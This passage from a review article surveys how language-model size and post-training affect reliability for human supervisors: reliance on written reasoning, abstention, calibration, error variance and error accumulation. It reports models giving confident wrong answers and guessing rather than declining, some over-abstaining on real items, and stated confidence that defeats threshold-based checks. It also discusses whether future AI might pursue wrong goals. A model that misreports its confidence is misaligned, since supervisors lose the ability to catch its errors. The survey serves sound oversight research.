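| Qwen3 8B | 88.8% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93.7% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 28.8% |
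| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.2% | 72.5% |

Reliance on the written steps rose with size in all three families. Xin nevertheless attributes this reliance mainly to capability, meaning the ability to carry out the steps correctly. Across all 25 models, the correlation between capability and reliance was 0.99. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 4B tracked the boxes about equally well and followed the altered step equally often, although the Gemma model has more than twice as many parameters.

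Comparing models of the same size before and after post-training supports this explanation. Before post-training, Qwen3 1.7B got the steps right 53.3% of the time and followed the altered step 38.4% of the time. Post-training raised these figures to 93.4% and 85.4%. In models with 4 billion or more parameters, which could already do the task, post-training made almost no difference to reliance.

Xin also looked at just the puzzles where the model's own steps had been correct up to the change. Among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well, reliance still increased with size (rank correlation 0.80), and Xin concludes that size matters somewhat beyond correctness. However, this comparison does not fully equalise the models' abilities, because following the altered step also requires carrying out every later swap correctly. Qwen3 1.7B usually got the early steps right but solved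 only 44.7% of the 24-swap puzzles, compared with 99.7% for Qwen3 14B. Some of the remaining size effect may come from larger models making fewer mistakes in the later steps.

Small models that did not follow the altered step rarely found the correct answer. Most produced another wrong arrangement or an unusable reply. At every size, final answers contradicted the model's own last written step in 2% of cases or fewer. Smaller models mostly made mistakes within their working, so a supervisor who compared only the last step with the answer would have found almost no errors.

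A model that relies on its written steps can go wrong when one of them is wrong. No model returned to the correct solution in more than 6% of cases after a step was changed. A larger model that wrote down the wrong altitude for an aircraft could carry the error through to the aircraft's clearance. In mathematics problems, by contrast, larger models tend to lose less accuracy when researchers insert mistakes into their reasoning. Xin explains that the question still contains the original numbers, so a capable model can recalculate.

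Larger models may also rely less on their written steps when a task is easy for them. Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that on many tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. In Xin's study, models that wrote no steps did no better than chance on puzzles with four or more swaps. With only two swaps, Qwen3 0.6B was right 9% of the time and Qwen3 14B 58% of the time. Because the larger model could often solve the short puzzle without written steps, a controller who checked its working on a similarly simple task might be reading steps that had not determined the answer.

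## Tests of abstention and confidence

A model that is likely to be wrong does less harm if it expresses doubt, because a controller who reads "I don't know" or "60% sure" has a reason to look the matter up. Researchers have therefore tested whether larger models decline more of the questions they cannot answer, and whether their confidence better predicts their mistakes. In both kinds of test, training has often made more difference than size.

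### Fewer refusals and more wrong answers

The best-known study of the question, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. The models ranged in size from 350 million to at least 176 billion parameters.

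The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and transformed text, for instance by putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each question came in 15 wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total. The researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant group included refusals and any other text that gave no answer.

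Volunteers rated how hard such questions are for people. The researchers used these ratings to give every question a difficulty between 0 and 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it. An operator could manage a model that never fails on easy questions, or one that always declines hard ones. The researchers found no range of difficulty where errors were rare, except for GPT-4 on the easier science questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones.

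The larger, instruction-tuned models gave more correct answers than the early ones, but they also more often gave a plausible wrong answer where the early models had given none. GPT-4 almost never avoided answering. Harder questions rarely made the larger models more likely to decline. Volunteers who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They caught errors dependably only in easy additions and in many of the anagrams, which are simple to verify.

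### Separating size from instruction tuning

OpenAI changed several things at once between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so comparing the GPT models cannot establish whether size or training caused the change. The other two families, Llama 2 and BLOOM, allow a better comparison because each size comes in a raw version, which has only been pretrained, and a version with the same pretraining that was then tuned to follow instructions. Llama 2 comes in three sizes and BLOOM in six.

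Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave far more wrong answers. Size also had an effect among the raw models, where wrong answers became considerably more common as the computing power used in training increased. For tuned models, Zhou and colleagues report only that wrong answers did not become rarer.

The result for raw models has limited relevance to an operator, because no control room would use a model in that state. Much of what counts as avoidance in a raw model is text that does not address the question, so a larger raw model may give more wrong answers simply because it has learned to answer the question. The tuned series also has a flaw, because the researchers had to compress the largest tuned BLOOM model to 4 bits per parameter to fit it on their hardware.

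The study's main measure of overconfident answering is the share of wrong answers among all answers that are not correct, or i/(a + i), where i is the number of incorrect answers and a the number of avoidant ones. This share can rise even if the number of wrong answers does not. Suppose a small model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 40 wrong, while a large one answers 50 correctly, declines 10 and gets 40 wrong. The measure rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because the large model declines fewer of the questions it fails to answer correctly. But an answer from the large model is much more likely to be right, since the share of wrong answers among those actually given falls from 67% to 44%.

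### Objections and later models

Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) found the study rigorous but dated. Pablo Haya Coll noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. The study therefore left out OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, and Haya Coll saw a clear improvement when he tried some of the paper's examples on a preview of that model. Andreas Kaltenbrunner doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long additions. Josep Curto noted that the volunteers were not experts, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

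Zhou and colleagues replied with dozens of examples from o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The preview of o1 unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, it took more than a minute and a half to give a wrong answer. The examples show that the problem persisted but not how often it occurred, and the researchers call them anecdotal.

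In a later benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 difficult factual questions to 36 models and instructed them to answer only if they were confident. Its "hallucination rate" is almost the same measure as the one in the *Nature* study, except that it also counts partly correct answers among those that are not correct. Their company, Artificial Analysis, keeps the benchmark up to date. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removes the easiest questions and covers the models of autumn 2026. The table gives results from both versions. Most of the figures in the third column, and some of the others, are calculated from the published scores.

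| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025 questions** | | | |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| **2026 questions** | | | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | about 69% |

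Among the 2025 models, those with more knowledge also guessed more. Within one generation, Artificial Analysis (2025) put the guessing rate at 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for the higher-tier Sonnet. Although Haiku guessed less, most of the answers it gave were wrong, while slightly more than half of Opus's were right.

Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception to this pattern. It answered far more questions correctly than any of the 2025 models, on a harder set, and gave more than ten correct answers for every wrong one. Claude Fable 5.1 answered even more questions correctly but guessed on most of those it could not answer. The results show that a very capable model need not guess, but they cannot be related to parameter count because neither developer publishes the size of its model.

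### Questions about things that do not exist

A doctor may misspell a drug's name or ask about a drug that does not exist. The safe response is to point out the error, and a model that supplies a dose instead could kill someone. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on this kind of question with 62,411 invented concepts, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Delta Air train crash", built by recombining parts of real ones. The researchers kept only concepts that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked models whether each concept exists, what it means, and when and where it began or happened. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the tested model abstained in each reply.

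The comparisons of model size used about 1,060 terms and 1,200 names. The table shows how often models answered as if the invented thing were real. The last column averages this rate over all eight combinations of question type and concept type.

| Model | Term: does it exist? | Term: what does it mean? | Name: does it exist? | Name: where? | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.8% | 22.8% | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.4% |
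| Qwen3 4B | 4.1% | 8.9% | 7.5% | 24.8% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 3.5% | 16.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 7.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 8.0% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The Qwen3 models abstained more reliably with each increase in size up to 14 billion parameters. The 32B model did worse than the 14B model on every kind of question, and worse than the 1.7B model on questions about where invented events took place. A jump from 16% to 43% across 1,200 names is far too large to be chance.

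The 32B model could still recognise invented terms. When asked directly whether a term exists, it made about as few errors as the 14B model. It failed mostly when the question assumed the term was real. The larger Llama model did slightly better than the smaller one when asked whether a term exists, but failed nearly twice as often when asked what an invented term means. Both large models could often identify a term as invented, but still answered questions that assumed it was real.

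Some of the smaller models' advantage may come from a general tendency to abstain. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented concepts, among them Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real and common ones. A grid engineer would soon stop consulting a model that says it doesn't recognize real equipment. The researchers also checked 64 abstaining replies by hand and found that 11 contained false information about something else.

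Among Google's closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated invented terms as real more often than the cheaper Flash did (25% of the time against 16%, averaged over the four questions), but it did slightly better on names. In the Princeton study of repeated runs, Pro's confidence predicted its success better than Flash's did. A model's confidence can therefore predict its success on a task fairly well even when the model still accepts a false premise.

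### Whether training explains the reversal

Jung and Gonen do not explain why the largest models did worse. Post-training is a plausible cause, because it teaches a model when to answer a question as asked and when to object to it.

The two Llama models come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3, so they differ in post-training as well as size. In the tests of instruction-following, Llama 3.3 70B did much better than Llama 3.1 70B, although both have the same number of parameters. Meta may have made the later model generally more compliant, which would help it follow instructions but make it worse at handling invented concepts. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that size had little effect on abstention among the Llama 3.1 models.

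The Qwen3 models belong to one generation, but their training also differed. According to the Qwen team's technical report, Alibaba put the 32B model through several stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but trained the models up to 14B largely to imitate bigger Qwen3 models. Abstention gets worse between the 14B and 32B models, exactly where the training method changes, so the training may explain the gap. However, a model that imitates a bigger one should also pick up some of its tendency to answer, and nobody has given the 14B and 32B models the same post-training to see whether the gap disappears.

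Several experiments confirm that training can move abstention this far without any change in size:

- *AbstentionBench* followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of an open post-training recipe. Fine-tuning on examples and on human preferences accounted for most of the improvement in abstention, and a later stage of reinforcement learning reduced it.
- *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained Qwen3 models for just ten steps on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem. Abstention on unanswerable graduate-level science questions nearly tripled, to 72.5% in the 4B model and 67.5% in the 8B model.
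- *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3B model to recognise unanswerable questions, and it matched or beat much larger models that had not had this training.
- Jung and Gonen compared general models with specialised versions of the same size. On invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma 4B answered as if they were real 47% of the time, against 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. Legal training had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B, raising the rate on invented legal terms from 64% to 90%.

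The legal model is a warning to anyone who assumes that a specialised model will be more careful in its own field.

Larger models still seem to abstain better in some settings. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) asked models about rooms they saw through a robot's camera, and the larger ones abstained better within both the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that larger reasoning models tended to abstain more on unanswerable questions. In the *AbstentionOPSD* experiment, Qwen3 1.7B reached a score of 80.4% after four training steps, then became overcautious and fell back to 73.1%, while the 4B and 8B models kept their gains.

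Knowledge probably explains part of this, because a model cannot reject a false premise if it lacks the relevant facts. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that models of 8 to 32 billion parameters misidentified the subject of a question in 55% of cases, compared with 12% for larger closed models. The larger models' advantage on details was much smaller. An engineer would probably notice an answer about the wrong substation, but not one that gave the wrong voltage limit for the right substation. The models compared come from different families, so this comparison too cannot separate the effect of size from that of training.

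### Measuring confidence

Instead of declining a question, a model can attach a level of confidence to its answer. Commonly, either the model states a percentage in its response or software reads the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's N answers into bins of similar confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

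ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose that a model classifies 100 alarms. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right, or 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A score of 0 is perfect.

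The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. In the example, the model was overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, and both count as error. For an operator, overconfidence is usually much more dangerous because it leads staff to skip checks, while underconfidence only wastes their time.

According to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies repeatedly found that larger models were better calibrated. Its own tests of confidence under changes in wording found a mild improvement with size, which varied with the model and how confidence was measured. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a simple explanation for such gains. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every model it tested. Larger models were right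 more often, so their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

A larger model would then be nearly as overconfident as a smaller one on a task that is hard for every model. The same study found that Qwen2.5 7B's confidence needed almost no correction on school science questions but a very large one on questions about common misconceptions. A model's calibration on routine alarms is therefore not evidence of its calibration in a rare emergency.

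Training can change calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) measured the expected calibration error of three Qwen3 models on mathematics, before and after two kinds of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before | After training for correct answers | After training for correct answers and accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.531 | 0.391 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.468 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
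| Qwen3 8B | 0.474 | 0.174 | 0.167 |

Before this training, all three models were badly calibrated, and size made little difference. Training for correct answers alone helped the larger models much more. When the training also rewarded accurate confidence, the smallest model caught up. It had the lowest calibration error of the three in this single run, although it still answered correctly much less often than the others.

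A model can also be asked to check its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that this check worked better in a 7B Qwen model than in a 1.5B one, but that an 8B DeepSeek model did worse than expected for its size.

### Replacing a large model with a smaller sibling

Companies often test a large model, find that a smaller one from the same family is almost as accurate, and switch to save money. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, examined what changes besides accuracy. They used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, three models that Meta had trained separately on the same data, and fine-tuned each for two tasks. The inference task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paraphrase task is to determine whether two questions mean the same thing.

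| Model | Accuracy | Average internal confidence | Expected calibration error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inference** | | | | |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 98.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 99.0% |
| **Paraphrase** | | | | |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 | 93.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 | 98.8% |
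| Llama 2 7B | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 | 99.0% |

The accuracies look similar, but on inference the 7B model made about 63% more errors than the 70B model (14.5% of answers against 8.9%).

Rai and colleagues calculated calibration error from the models' internal probabilities and found no consistent relationship with size. The 70B model had the highest error on inference and the lowest on paraphrases. Its high error on inference is of the harmless kind, however, because the model was underconfident. It was right 91% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%. The researchers also report the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily because it squares the gap between the probabilities and the true answer. The 70B model had the best Brier score on both tasks.

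Stated confidence differed by model size. The 7B model's was about 99% on both tasks and the 13B model's was nearly as high, so neither model's stated confidence helped identify its mistakes. The 70B model's stated confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy on average.

The researchers also compared which words influenced each answer. They used LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate the influence of each word on a model's output, and took the three most influential words for each model. They measured overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists, so two lists with one word in common score 0.2 and lists with two in common score 0.5. Between the 70B and 7B models, the average overlap on inference was 0.19 with LIME and 0.34 with SHAP. The models often relied on different words to reach the same answer, which matters if the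 smaller model relies on words that will be missing or misleading in operation.

These overlaps are less certain than the calibration results. LIME and SHAP gave very different overlaps between the 70B and 13B models, 0.21 and 0.57 respectively. The study also did not compare two separately trained models of the same size, which might overlap just as little.

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Rai and colleagues chose it because few newer families offer three separately trained sizes that fit on one graphics card. They fine-tuned all three models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected the sizes differently. Both tasks have a fixed list of answers, unlike a clearance or a treatment plan. The exact figures are therefore weak evidence about current models, but the researchers found similar mismatches in older language models and image classifiers.

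Validation of one model size does not carry over to another, so an operator would have to repeat the tests and set a new confidence threshold before switching. Suppose that an operator has tested the 70B model on the inference task and has staff check every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. They would check about 47% of its answers. If the operator switched to the 7B model and kept the rule, staff would check none of its answers and miss all its errors, because that model stated at least 90% confidence every time. Switching from the 7B model to the 70B model would also change the workload if the 90% threshold applied to internal probabilities. The share of answers needing a check would rise from 47% to 68%, even though the 70B model is more accurate.

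## Controlled scaling experiments and theory

Most of the comparisons so far used models released by companies, which differ in training as well as size. Some researchers have instead trained small models that differ only in size, or split errors into parts to see which shrink as models grow. Others have derived mathematical limits that apply to models of any size. Their results help explain how a larger model can make fewer errors while its failures are still hard to predict.

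### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

A model can get a question wrong by giving the same wrong answer every time, or by giving different answers from one attempt to the next. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, measured both with the rule

error = bias² + variance

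Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error, with each summed over all the questions in a test. It ranges from 0, when the errors are the same on every attempt, to 1, when all of the error comes from variation between attempts.

Because the measure is a ratio, it can rise while both parts of the error fall, as two invented models show.

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
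|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The large model varies half as much as the small one and has a quarter of its error, but its error-incoherence is twice as high.

The same thing can happen on a single question. One version of the measure uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the model's answer and the right one. If a small model picks the right answer in 30% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in the other 70%, its bias² is 0.98 and its variance is 0.42, so its error-incoherence is 0.42/1.40, or 0.30. If a larger model picks the right answer in 70% of attempts and the same wrong answer in the rest, bias² falls to 0.18, variance stays at 0.42 and error-incoherence rises to 0.70. Whenever a model's answers are split between the right answer and a single wrong one, this version of error-incoherence equals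 the model's success rate.

On questions that small models nearly always get wrong, a rise in error-incoherence can be a sign of progress. On easy questions, improvement can lower it. For example, a model that gets each of 100 questions right in 80% of attempts could score 0.80, while one that always gets 98 of them right and always fails the other two would score 0.

### Easy and hard questions in the Qwen3 series

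Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 exam questions from 57 subjects and on a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of sample questions placed before it, so the variance includes sensitivity to the surrounding text as well as variation between identical runs. The researchers grouped the questions by how long Qwen3 32B had reasoned about them and used these groups as a measure of difficulty.

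Larger models made fewer errors in every difficulty group, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in all groups, while variance fell quickly on the easy questions but slowly on the hardest. Errors on easy questions therefore became more coherent as the models grew, and those on the hardest became somewhat less coherent, though this second trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern. Llama 3 was an exception on the exam questions, where its errors did not become less coherent with size even in the hardest group.

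Sorting the questions into difficulty groups by the 32B model's own reasoning length may exaggerate the pattern. Long reasoning and high error-incoherence tend to go together, so the hardest group could contain questions on which that model was unusually erratic. Reasoning lengths were similar across the Qwen3 models, which limits the problem. The 32B model also had different post-training from the smaller models, so even this series does not isolate the effect of size.

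Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. At similar reasoning lengths, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones were more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini also had higher error-incoherence on questions that took more reasoning and on software repairs that took more actions.

Question difficulty could explain this link, because harder questions take more reasoning. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the answers with longer reasoning were much more incoherent. The LessWrong post *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. Short arguments may make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while long arguments can be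 built for several. The link would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

Operators can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. In a test with o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, and the bias stayed the same. For the two invented models above, averaging four attempts would cut the small model's error by 19%, from 0.40 to 0.325, and the large model's by 38%, from 0.10 to 0.0625. A control room could average several fault diagnoses or load forecasts, but not switching commands that it cannot undo.

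### Training models to imitate an optimizer

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained their own models, ranging from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters and all using the same data, to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. The function curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. An ordinary optimization program produced 20,000 sample paths towards the lowest point, each 4,096 steps long. The models learned to take the current position as a string of digits and output the program's next step.

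The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points. After every step, the model had to continue from its own previous output, much as an agent has to work with the results of its own actions. Larger models followed the correct path for longer and finished closer to the target. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so variance made up more of the larger models' remaining error. Some of the smallest models stopped making progress partway, which kept their variance down.

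Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Unlike in the exam tests, the variance here comes from differences between starting points. The models always chose the most probable digit, so a repeated run from the same starting point would normally follow the same path. The variance is therefore evidence that a larger model's remaining errors depended on where it started, but not that the model would behave differently if it faced the same situation twice.

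### Criticism and replies

The paper drew several critical responses. In the most detailed, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) argues that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger in most of the experiments, and that the abstract emphasises the exceptions. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, it fell in four of the five groups of exam questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM also objects to calling a ratio "incoherence", because a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent although it would hardly ever be wrong.

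Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. Two of the paper's three main comparisons show error-incoherence rising with intelligence. However, one is the optimizer experiment, and the other is a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organisations, well-known humans and AI models by intelligence, while others ranked them by coherence. The survey records opinions about very different things, so it is not evidence about language models of different sizes.

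The two sides agree more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sohl-Dickstein describes the relationship between model size and coherence as complex, and the link between task length and coherence as much more robust. On size, Sohl-Dickstein claims only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent on a fixed task. The team revised its blog post to clarify that the measure is separate from the overall error rate. In the comments on RobertM's post, a team member conceded that the original term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

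Much of the dispute is about whether future AI systems will steadily pursue wrong goals or fail in ways more like industrial accidents. The commenter David Johnston partly defended the paper, arguing that a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, so a large share of variance is some evidence against that danger. Another commenter pointed out that randomness can be the best strategy, as it is in many games, and that the measure may then treat skilful play as incoherent. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the more practical objection that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

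The total error and its two parts are more useful to an operator than the ratio. Consistent mistakes are easier to manage, as Rabanser and colleagues argued, but a second attempt is more likely to expose inconsistent ones.

### False claims that build up within a response

Long reports give a model more chances to make errors, and an early false statement can affect what follows. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this in six Qwen3 models, two OLMo 3 models and three Llama 3 models. The models wrote biographies, answered open-ended factual questions and described things that real users had asked chatbots about. Claude split each response into claims and checked them against web pages.

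Chakrabarti estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start of a typical response and the relative increase in that share by the end. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the starting share fell by a factor of up to seven, while the relative increase grew by a factor of up to 39. Chakrabarti concludes in the abstract that bigger language models are less reliable.

The table gives the results for the open-ended questions. The fourth column is calculated from the two before it. The first three columns of figures describe a typical response, while the last is an average over all responses, so it does not match them exactly.

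| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise | Unsupported at the end | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 37.1% |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 51.7% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 59.3% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 65.0% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 68.7% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 75.2% |

On these questions, every increase in size made the models more accurate at both the start and the end. The last claims of the 32B model were about as accurate as the first claims of the 4B model. Across all three families and all three kinds of question, the overall share of supported claims rose in 22 of 24 steps from one size to the next. Both exceptions were between Qwen3 14B and 32B.

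The 39-fold figure comes from the biographies, where the share of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% in relative terms for Qwen3 1.7B and by 229.6% for Qwen3 32B. But 90.1% of the 1.7B model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its relative rise could not have exceeded 11%. The 32B model started at 13.8%, so its share could have risen by more than 600%. In percentage points, the rises were about 5 and 32, a six-fold difference.

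Larger models also wrote more claims per biography, so a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer errors. Multiplying the average number of claims by the share that were unsupported gives about four false claims per biography for the 0.6B model and more than five for the 1.7B and 4B models, but fewer than three for the 14B and 32B models. Moving from a tiny model to a slightly larger one could therefore add false statements to a report.

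Some of the decline within responses seems to grow with model size. Chakrabarti also reports the decline in log-odds, a scale on which a high starting error rate leaves as much room for an increase as a low one. On the open-ended questions, Qwen3's decline grew from 0.40 at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.00 at 4 billion, then stayed between 0.81 and 1.14 in larger models. The largest OLMo and Llama models also declined faster than the smallest on these questions. There was no similar pattern on the biographies, where the larger OLMo model's decline was not statistically significant.

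The results therefore do not support the title's claim if reliability includes how often a model is right. They support a narrower warning about predictability. A reader who finds the opening of a Qwen3 32B report sound will overestimate the rest more than a reader of the 0.6B model's report, which is poor from the first line.

### One false claim after another

Chakrabarti also examined whether one false claim makes another false claim more likely. The table includes only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which excludes topics that a model knew either perfectly or not at all.

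| Qwen3 model | Next claim unsupported, after a supported one | Next claim unsupported, after an unsupported one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with model size, but both error rates fall. The difference between them is 6 percentage points in the smallest model and about 20 in each of the other three. Some of this difference may arise without one error causing the next, because neighbouring claims often concern the same subtopic, and a model that lacks the facts for one may lack them for the next.

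To look for a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a larger model, the oracle. For each possible token, the disagreement δ is the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the oracle's. Its average square splits into two parts:

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the second part risk. If a model gives "climb" and "descend" 50% each, while the oracle gives them 80% and 20%, the values of δ are −0.47 and 0.92, the square of their average is 0.05 and the risk is 0.48. Risk made up 31% of the total error in Qwen3 1.7B and 49% in Qwen3 14B. Both parts were smaller in the larger model, so the composition of the error again changed as the total shrank.

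An intervention gives stronger evidence that this disagreement matters. When a model diverged too far from the oracle, Chakrabarti adjusted its token probabilities to reduce the risk while keeping the average disagreement fixed. The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% in six models from three families. The method requires running the larger model alongside the smaller one, so an operator able to run both might simply use the larger model.

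The model's uncertainty signals an error only briefly. In the Qwen3 models, it jumped at the first false claim and lost half of that increase within one token, while the disagreement with the oracle lasted several tokens. Semantic entropy, a detector that checks whether repeated answers differ in meaning, scored false claims that directly followed another false claim about 30% lower than the first one. A supervisor who relies on the model's uncertainty should therefore recheck everything after the first false claim, including passages where uncertainty is low.

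### A ceiling set by missing information

Some errors remain at any size because the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this as a ceiling:

R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y)

Here X is the input and Y the correct output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and I(X;Y) is the difference between them.

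Suppose a fault is equally likely to be on any of four power lines, an uncertainty of two bits. An alarm message narrows it down to two lines, leaving one bit. A model that sees only this message can reach an accuracy of at most 0.5 in naming the right line, whatever its size. If it also receives relay readings that identify the line, this ceiling rises to 1.

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. It assumes that the model has access only to the input, and that any randomness in its output is unrelated to the missing context. This assumption is doubtful for factual questions, which Majumdar counts among the tasks where context may be missing. Training may have stored the missing fact in the model's weights, and a larger model can store more facts. Increasing model size could then close part of a gap that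 the theory attributes to the input.

R* is also not a limit on accuracy. If two causes of a fault are equally common and the alarm makes one of them 90% likely, the ceiling is only about 0.53, but a model that always names the likelier cause is right 90% of the time. A model that always says "dead" for a live line and "live" for a dead one is always wrong, but it would reach a ceiling of 1 because its answers carry all the information about the line's state. The ceiling doesn't limit run-to-run consistency either, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

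Majumdar divides the gap below 1 into a part that more context could close and a part that would remain because the right answer depends on taste or judgment. Retrieved documents, measurements and tools can close only the first part. Most questions about the state of a grid or an aircraft fall into that part because they have definite, measurable answers. This fits the power-system tests, in which GPT-5.4 became much more accurate once it had verified network data.

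### Longer outputs and scarce training data

A second result in Majumdar's theory concerns length. If every step has a probability of at least ε of an unacceptable error, the chance that an output of L steps is acceptable is at most

e^(−εL)

With ε at 0.001, this limit is 61% for 500 steps but only 0.7% for 5,000. A better model with ε at 0.0001 would raise the limit for 5,000 steps to 61%. Greater size could therefore make longer tasks possible, but the limit would still fall as the number of steps increased.

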